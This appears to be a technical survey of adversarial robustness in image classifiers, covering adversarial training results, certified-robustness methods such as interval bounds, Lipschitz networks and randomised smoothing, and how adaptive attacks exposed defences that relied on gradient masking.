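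*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all three losses on CIFAR-10. The model is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network; the two numbers in its name give its depth and width. The last column shows results under Adaptive Auto Attack, a stronger attack than plain PGD.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack |
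|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's objective | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| TRADES | 85.66% | 58.46% | 54.08% |
| MART | 83.90% | 59.05% | 52.19% |

MART leads under PGD, beating Mądry's objective by 2.61 points, but that margin shrinks to 0.39 points under the stronger attack. TRADES keeps its full advantage here, though its results can also be misleading. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a 2025 finding that some combinations of batch size, β and learning rate make TRADES networks mask their gradients, so gradient-based attacks miss adversarial examples that still exist.

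### Robust overfitting

Networks trained adversarially for too long become less robust on new images while still improving on the training set, a problem called robust overfitting. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it began at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when they reduced the size of the weight updates. Robust accuracy on test images then fell rapidly. Under ordinary training, the same reduction lowered test accuracy only marginally.

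The team traced the fall in test accuracy to hard training images, which they identified by how often the network misclassified them during training. As test accuracy fell, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 images. Its accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change.

Further experiments suggested that the network was memorising the hard images. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest reached 100% when they were in the training set, but was 0% when the team left them out. The team also trained networks on the 10,000 hardest images alone. Ordinary training produced 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as good as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training produced 19.92% clean accuracy and only 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes.

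Removing training data can therefore help. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The best number to remove depended on the budget, and the gain began to shrink when more than about a fifth of the images were removed.

Lee and colleagues got a better result by keeping every image and softening the labels of the hard ones. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target of, say, 0.9 for the true class, with the other 0.1 divided equally among the wrong classes. Applied equally to all images, it raised robust accuracy only from 51.80% to 51.99%. When harder images got more smoothing but the average amount stayed the same, robust accuracy reached 54.03% and clean accuracy hardly changed, at 87.13%. Label smoothing therefore helped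 mainly on images that the network would otherwise have memorised.

An older remedy is to stop training early and keep the version of the network that is most accurate under attack on a few held-out images. On the leaderboard, the early-stopped network from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) has 53.42% robust accuracy, against 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which is half as wide. Some apparent gains from new losses may therefore be due to when training stopped.

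### Generated training images

Adding training data helps more, and the added images can be artificial. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new labelled images in the same style. In three leaderboard entries that use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy was 57.14% without added images, 66.10% with 100 million generated images, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. The training methods differed in other ways too, so the images may not explain the whole gain.

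In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on different proportions of real and generated images. With only real images, its accuracy was 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% generated images, its accuracy rose to 94.40% and 73.77%, respectively. Using only generated images was nearly as good, with 73.56% accuracy under attack. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so the generated images probably helped this model more than they would help a convolutional network.

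### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues ran 238 training runs to find out how robustness depends on scale. Their networks had from 6 million to 316 million weights, and their training sets had from 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the results with the formula

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of images and *L* a TRADES loss on attacked test images. The exponent β is separate from the weighting in TRADES. For perfect generated images, they estimated α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and *E* = 0.48.

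Because the exponents are small, the loss falls slowly. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights (2^(1/0.24)), and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the number of weights times the number of images, so halving both terms takes over 350 times as much. The constant *E* stays the same however many weights or images are used. The team converted loss to accuracy with a straight-line fit, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*, which gives a ceiling of about 90% when *L* is 0.48.

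According to the fitted formula, earlier record-holding networks were also too large for the computation used to train them. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, beating the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and was trained with the same amount of computation. The team's largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

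To estimate human accuracy on the attacked test images, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them, because this one targeted the network.

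With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true class, even though the definition of an adversarial example requires it. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and human accuracy would be 96.46%.

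Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, and hundreds of millions of times the computation they used to set their own record. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the measured range and covers only one family of networks and one training method. It is evidence against simply scaling up current methods, but a more efficient method could lower the estimate.

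### Where the record stands

Published rankings of CIFAR-10 defences disagree, partly because some rely on AutoAttack alone and others are out of date. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 scaling-law network first. The leading results are:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% | 74.97% |
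| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same WideResNet with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse is an add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training. It sets internal values that are close to their average equal to that average, which should erase the small variations an attack introduces. It also removes gradient information that AutoAttack needs. An attack that uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients lowered accuracy under attack from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the same network without MeanSparse. An earlier network also did worse with MeanSparse, scoring 68.94% compared with 71.07% without it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.25% with the add-on and 42.66% without it.

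Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports improving leading networks with an add-on that classifies images by their distance from typical examples of each class. Wang warns that the design disrupts gradients and that standard attacks would overstate its robustness, so Wang also attacks it through substitute networks.

The vision transformer, published in 2025, does not appear on the leaderboard. It has no component like MeanSparse's and used ordinary TRADES training, so its AutoAttack score is more believable, although nobody appears to have tried an attack designed for it. Much of its lead comes from scale. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 epochs scored 71.31%, only slightly above the 70.69% of a WideResNet trained in much the same way. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a larger transformer and 10,000 epochs.

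### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report a robust network's clean accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for RobustBench's models, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, published from 2018 to 2024. The 96 with a matching baseline were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

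Many of those matches are approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary score for the exact architecture. For the 41 exact matches, the gap averaged 7.92 points and ranged from 2.18 to 15.76. One figure caption in the paper gives a narrower range of 4.8 to 7.8 points, but this doesn't match the paper's detailed results.

The drop in clean accuracy depends on the task. Across all matched networks, it averaged 3.50 points for CIFAR-10 under an L2 budget of 0.5, 8.52 for ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.47 for CIFAR-100 at 8/255. These figures don't perfectly isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Bunzel took the baselines from published work with different training recipes, and many robust networks were trained on extra or generated images that the baselines lacked. Since such images also raise clean accuracy, adversarial training could lower it by more than the measured gap.

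The β parameter in TRADES gives some control over how much clean accuracy is lost, but raising it does not always increase robustness. In tests on the smaller transformer, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy rose from 71.22% at β = 2 to a peak of 71.31% at β = 3, then fell to 70.69% at β = 6.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can backfire when training images are few and the attack removes the information that identifies the class. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a simple linear classifier. Each input in their model has one useful number, which is +*r*/2 for one class and −*r*/2 for the other, and many that are pure noise. The attacker can only move the useful number towards zero, by less than *r*/2, so a classifier that used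 this number alone would never fail.

With fewer training examples than noise dimensions, however, the classifier can also separate the training set using noise. Adversarial training moves the examples closer together along the useful direction, which makes that direction look less useful. The learned weight on it is proportional to *r* − 2ε, where ε is the training budget, while the noise directions keep the same strength. If *r* is 12 and ε is 4.5, the useful direction's weight relative to the noise falls to 3/12, or a quarter, of its value under ordinary training. Robust error then rises steadily with the training budget, according to the theorem.

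The same thing happened with photographs. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker changed the lighting on the bird or added motion blur. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the networks slightly less sensitive to the attack but increased clean errors by more, so robust accuracy fell. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training began to help with about 200 images. It also lowered robust accuracy on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a square of 2 by 2 pixels, and searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training made the result worse.

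This is consistent with the leaderboard results, which come from large training sets and small changes spread over the whole image. But it matters for anyone who wants to protect a classifier with only a few dozen examples against stickers, shadows or blur.

### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes used in training, but its protection against other changes, including larger ones, is unreliable. Clarysse and colleagues cite a finding by Mądry's team that robust error (the error rate under attack) rises sharply when the changes allowed in testing are larger than those allowed in training.

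Adversarial training under one norm also leaves gaps in protection against attacks under another. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 127 steps, whereas L-infinity training at 8/255 limits each change to 8 steps. Rotations, blur and colour changes can fall outside both budgets.

Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy was below random guessing, even for networks that did better on average. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks across several norms, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 percentage points below average accuracy.

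## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness?

Accuracy under attack only shows that particular attacks failed. A certificate proves that every input within a stated distance of a given image, the certified radius, gets the same label, so even attacks that nobody has invented yet can't change the label within that radius. But researchers can prove this for far fewer images than survive the known attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best network in a June 2026 comparison had correct and provably stable labels for 40.39% of test images. The record holder for adversarial training classified 74.97% correctly under AutoAttack.

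### What a certificate asserts

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a certificate for it, so that it stays wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε.

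Attacks can miss adversarial examples and certifiers can miss proofs, so the two approach the true robust accuracy from opposite sides. *LiST* (2026) states the relation as

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

For a single network, the proven lower bound on robust accuracy can be far below the upper bound found by attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. It withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of the test images, but a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove anything about the first ten. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere below 42%, since failing to prove robustness does not show that a network is vulnerable.

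The team then trained a second network of the same design to be easy to verify. It withstood AutoAttack on 36.69% of images and was proved robust on 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. Its clean accuracy was 53.69%, almost 20 points below the first network's 73.55%.

### Complete verification

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no change within a given budget can alter an image's label or produces an adversarial example. It treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities. This system is hard to solve because of the ReLU, a common unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign gives the verifier two cases to consider, so 30 such units give over a billion combinations.

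Reluplex, a solver that Katz and co-authors published in 2017, is designed to avoid most of these cases. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it searches, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and co-authors also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Newer verifiers, including the one that Melis and colleagues used, compute quick approximate bounds first and split units only where those bounds are inconclusive.

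In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues used the Reluplex solver to check whether limited changes could make a network label one handwritten 6 as each of the other nine digits. The changes applied to features extracted by the network's earlier layers, so the limits are not measured in pixel values. Changes of up to 0.2 could not produce any of the nine labels. At 0.3 the 6 could become a 5, and at 0.5 it could become a 5 or an 8. The solver ruled out the other seven digits even at 0.6.

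### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives up exactness for speed. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, one layer at a time. Consider a toy classifier with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.1)

Its logits are *h*₁ for cat, 2*h*₂ + 0.3 for dog and 0.5 − *h*₂ for truck. For the input *x*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0.4, they are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, so the prediction is cat. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows:

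1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The quantity *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.1 lies between 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3.
3. After the ReLUs, *h*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.3.
4. The logits lie between 0.8 and 1.2 for cat, 0.3 and 0.9 for dog, and 0.2 and 0.5 for truck.

The lowest possible cat logit is 0.3 above the highest possible truck logit, so no permitted change can make the classifier label this cat a truck. But the lowest possible cat logit is 0.1 below the highest possible dog logit, so IBP can't rule out the label "dog".

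Dog is also impossible, but IBP cannot prove it. The cat logit falls to 0.8 only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both at their lowest, while the dog logit reaches 0.9 only when *x*₁ is at its highest. These cannot happen together, but IBP bounds each logit separately and so does not rule out the combination. Cat's smallest actual lead over dog is 0.1, at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.3. A method like this is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies an image wrongly but fails to certify some images that are robust.

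### Convex relaxation

A convex relaxation preserves part of the connection that IBP loses. Suppose a ReLU's input *a* could be anywhere from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. The graph of the ReLU has a bend at zero, and the relaxation replaces it with the smallest triangle that contains it:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *a*, and *h* ≤ *u*(*a* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

These constraints are all linear, so a computer can find the worst case efficiently. The relaxed network can produce every output of the real one and some others. If the true class keeps its lead in the relaxed network, it also keeps its lead in the real one.

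In the toy classifier, the input to *h*₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and the upper edge of the triangle is *h*₂ ≤ 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Cat's lead over dog is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 0.3, so

lead ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 1.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.3 = −0.5*x*₁ + 2.5*x*₂ − 0.3

At the original input, the right-hand side is 0.4. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 0.3. Cat's score therefore stays at least 0.1 above dog's, so the attacker cannot make the model answer dog. The bound is exact here because the worst input lies at a corner where the triangle touches the ReLU. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true worst case usually grows from layer to layer.

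Wong and Kolter made this practical for training in a 2018 paper, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Solving a full linear program for every image would be too slow, so they worked with its dual, a companion problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. One calculation, much like a backward pass through the network, supplies a good solution. For each wrong class *i*, it gives a number *J*ᵢ such that

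*z*_y(*x*′) − *z*ᵢ(*x*′) ≥ *J*ᵢ for every *x*′ within the budget

Each wrong class has its own bound, so a CIFAR-10 image needs nine bounds and an ImageNet image needs 999. The image gets a certificate only if every bound is positive, which proves that the attack cannot make the classifier choose any of the wrong classes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies the same rule with a newer method. Separate bounds also make it possible to weight each wrong class by how harmful that mistake would be.

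Certified training puts these bounds into the loss. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + Σ exp(*z*ᵢ − *z*_y)), where the sum is over the wrong classes. Replacing each *z*ᵢ − *z*_y with −*J*ᵢ gives an upper bound on the loss under any attack within the budget. Adversarial training instead uses only the loss measured under one attack.

In practice, networks trained with crude interval bounds reach higher certified accuracy than those trained with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds should help. Melis and colleagues cite a finding that tighter relaxations make the training problem less smooth and harder to optimise. The leading methods now combine interval bound propagation (IBP) with adversarial training. The method from Melis and colleagues adds an IBP loss to a term that trains the network to match, on an attacked image, the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean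 image.

### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input. If a network's logits have constant *L* in the L2 norm, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 × *L* per unit of distance. The label therefore cannot change within

(*z*_y − max over *i* ≠ *y* of *z*ᵢ) / (√2 × *L*)

The earlier estimate of the distance to the decision boundary divided the same gap by a local gradient. This method divides the gap by a limit on the gradient that holds everywhere, so the result is a proven minimum distance, and computing it takes only one forward pass.

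Computing *L* exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network this is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, often with weight matrices that preserve lengths. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, the true class led by 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. In a network with a constant of 1, the true class led by only 0.34, but the certified radius was about 0.24.

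In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz-based certification to two billion weights. They replaced convolutions with an operation that shifts some features by one position, which preserves vector lengths exactly. Transformers are harder to certify this way because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size or design. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a base classifier, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the base classifier alone.

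Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy as class A with probability *p*_A and as the runner-up, B, with probability *p*_B. An attacker who moves the image a distance *r* also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. How many votes can A lose? Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier separates A from the rest along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Only the noise along that one direction then matters. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, A's share of the votes after the move is at least

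Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ)

By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ). A keeps its lead as long as the lower limit for A is above the upper limit for B, which is true for every *r* below

*R* = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

If the two probabilities are the only known facts about the base classifier, no larger L2 radius can be proved.

If σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.60 and *p*_B = 0.30, then Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.524, so the radius is 0.25 × 0.777, or about 0.19. In the worst case at that distance, A and B each get about 45% of the votes. The noise is far larger than the change it protects against, with a typical L2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, on a CIFAR-10 image.

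Most implementations do not estimate *p*_B. They assume that every vote not cast for A could go to B, so *p*_B = 1 − *p*_A and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). In the example, *p*_B becomes 0.40 and the radius shrinks to about 0.13. This assumption is safe but ignores how the wrong votes are divided. If nine wrong classes shared the 40% equally, the full formula would give a radius of about 0.49, but the simplified one would still give 0.13. The votes are labels given to noisy copies of the image, so equal softmax probabilities for the wrong classes on the clean image would not guarantee an equal split.

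### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate, A.
2. Classify 10,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower limit for *p*_A that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

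If A gets 6,000 of the 10,000 votes, the lower limit for *p*_A is about 0.585, and the radius falls from 0.13 to about 0.11. With 60 votes out of 100, the limit would be below one half and the certifier would abstain, which counts as a failure in certified accuracy. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is about 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, or 1.6 in this example.

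Estimating *p*_B as well can help, as Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. The certifier must then divide its permitted risk of error among all the classes it bounds. With 6,000 votes for A, 3,000 for B and nine wrong classes to bound, the radius is still about 0.17. Dividing the risk among a thousand classes makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this effect by cutting the effective number of classes, typically to between three and five.

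Certification takes a lot of computation because it needs many samples. *RRISE* (2026) tests standard smoothing with 500 to 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and researchers often certify only a few hundred test images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids the vote over noisy copies. It models the output of a pretrained image encoder as a set of Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and calculates the radius from their shapes. The guarantee weakens as the real data depart from those shapes.

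The base classifier must also recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later work puts a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise. The proof still holds because the two together are another base classifier. But the denoiser makes mistakes, so in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that it handled badly and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

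### Current certified accuracies

The table gives leading results from 2025 and 2026, plus those for SortNet, an older design with a Lipschitz constant of 1. An L2 distance of 36/255 is about 0.14, and 108/255 is about 0.42.

| Method | Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with adversarial training (Melis and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
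| The same method | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| The same network | CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Denoised smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| The same method | CIFAR-10, L2 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
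| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network trained for a larger radius | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Denoised smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | ImageNet, L2 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| The same method | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 79% | 64% |

On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks do better than smoothing at very small radii but worse at larger ones. On ImageNet, smoothing does far better, but its figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% could be off by about nine points either way. Its CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images.

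Smoothing has improved considerably on ImageNet since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Progress on CIFAR-10 is less clear. A 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacked images still scores slightly higher at 0.5, with 63.4%. Some later claims of record results also depend on which methods are included in the comparison. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports beating all its baselines with 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, but Hedayatnia and colleagues had already reported 54.6% and 56% in those settings.

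Much of the 35-point gap between the best certified accuracy and the best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 probably comes from differences in scale and training data. In Melis and colleagues' small architecture, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the certified network's proven accuracy differed by only about six points at 8/255 and about seven at 2/255. Generated images can also help certified networks, and they improved one of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255.

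### What certificates leave uncovered

A certificate in one norm can guarantee very little in another. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An L2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one of them from 0 to 255, but if all the values change equally, each can move by only about 0.66 on that scale. The strong ImageNet results for smoothing therefore prove almost nothing about the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255. None of these certificates covers a rotation, a crop or a sticker that changes the image by more than the radius.

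The certified region may also contain images whose true class has changed, and for these the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer clearly showed their original class.

A certificate from smoothing has a small chance of being false. If that chance is 0.001 for each image, we would expect up to ten false certificates in 10,000. Hu and colleagues consider this risk unacceptable where security depends on the guarantee.

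Deterministic certificates can fail too, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the software rounds its numbers. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors of this general kind in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded at an even higher rate.

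## How can real robustness be told from a failed attack?

Certificates exist for only some networks and images, so most claims of robustness depend on failed attacks. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the attack missed one that does. Specialists who re-examined published defences have repeatedly found adversarial examples that the original attacks missed.

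### Flat and jagged losses

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks on a model fail even though adversarial examples still exist. For a model without gradient masking, suppose an attacker can darken one pixel in a picture of a cat by δ, between 0 and 8, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" is 2 − 0.4δ. The difference falls steadily and reaches zero at δ = 5, so an attacker who follows the gradient soon gets the label "dog".

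Now suppose the designer adds a step that rounds δ to the nearest multiple of 2 before classifying the picture. The lead then falls in steps. It is 2 until δ = 1, then 1.2, then 0.4, and it drops to −0.4 when δ passes 5. The wrong region still begins at δ = 5, but the slope is now zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who relies on the slope never changes δ.

A jagged loss can be even more misleading, because if each stair tilts slightly upwards, the slope leads the attacker back towards the original picture. Trying δ = 6 would work in both cases, but an image has thousands of values, and random changes to all of them rarely point in a harmful direction.

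*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found a loss of this kind in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. Changing a picture by less than 0.1% made the true class's lead jump between levels. The gradient was correct within each level but did not predict the jumps. The team instead estimated the average slope around the picture from 20,000 random perturbations. With perturbations limited to 8/255, their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the published 50.0% to 0.16%.

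### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If *g* is a step that cleans the image, *f* is the classifier, and *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, the attacker can treat *g* as if it did nothing:

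∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*, evaluated at the point *g*(*x*)

In the staircase example, this restores the slope of −0.4 and the attack reaches the wrong region.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or the network each time the model runs, so the gradient for one random draw can differ greatly from the gradient for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws at every step of the attack. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

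Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, for example to clean an image gradually. The derivative of the whole chain is a product of many factors, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than 10⁻¹⁵. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so that the gradient need not pass through that step. BPDA can also work.

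Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within each paper's own threat model. The table shows four of the six. The first and last results are for CIFAR-10 and the others are for ImageNet.

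| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as compression or rebuilding the picture from patches | Shattered, in some cases also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
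| PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and the network from Mądry's team kept 47% accuracy. Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. A network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, a form of masking, had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to produce difficult examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

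The same mistakes continued long after 2018. Talluri describes *DiffBreak*, a 2025 study of defences that use a diffusion model to clean each image. Earlier tests had computed gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and used too few random samples. When *DiffBreak* corrected both errors, the defences' apparent robustness collapsed.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They investigated whether this had solved the problem of mistaking a failed attack for real robustness.

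The team chose thirteen defences that reviewers had accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and the team reported on every defence it first selected. The thirteen include output codes, ensembles and a replacement for cross-entropy, which later sections cover. The team got around all thirteen, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a comparable undefended model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The results show that peer review and an adaptive test were not enough to catch a false claim, though not that every defence of the period would fail, because the team picked the thirteen by hand.

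The attacks needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defence. Others had written a new but flawed one.

Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the logits over the blends. Its designers tested it by averaging several perturbations, each made separately by an attack that mostly failed, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

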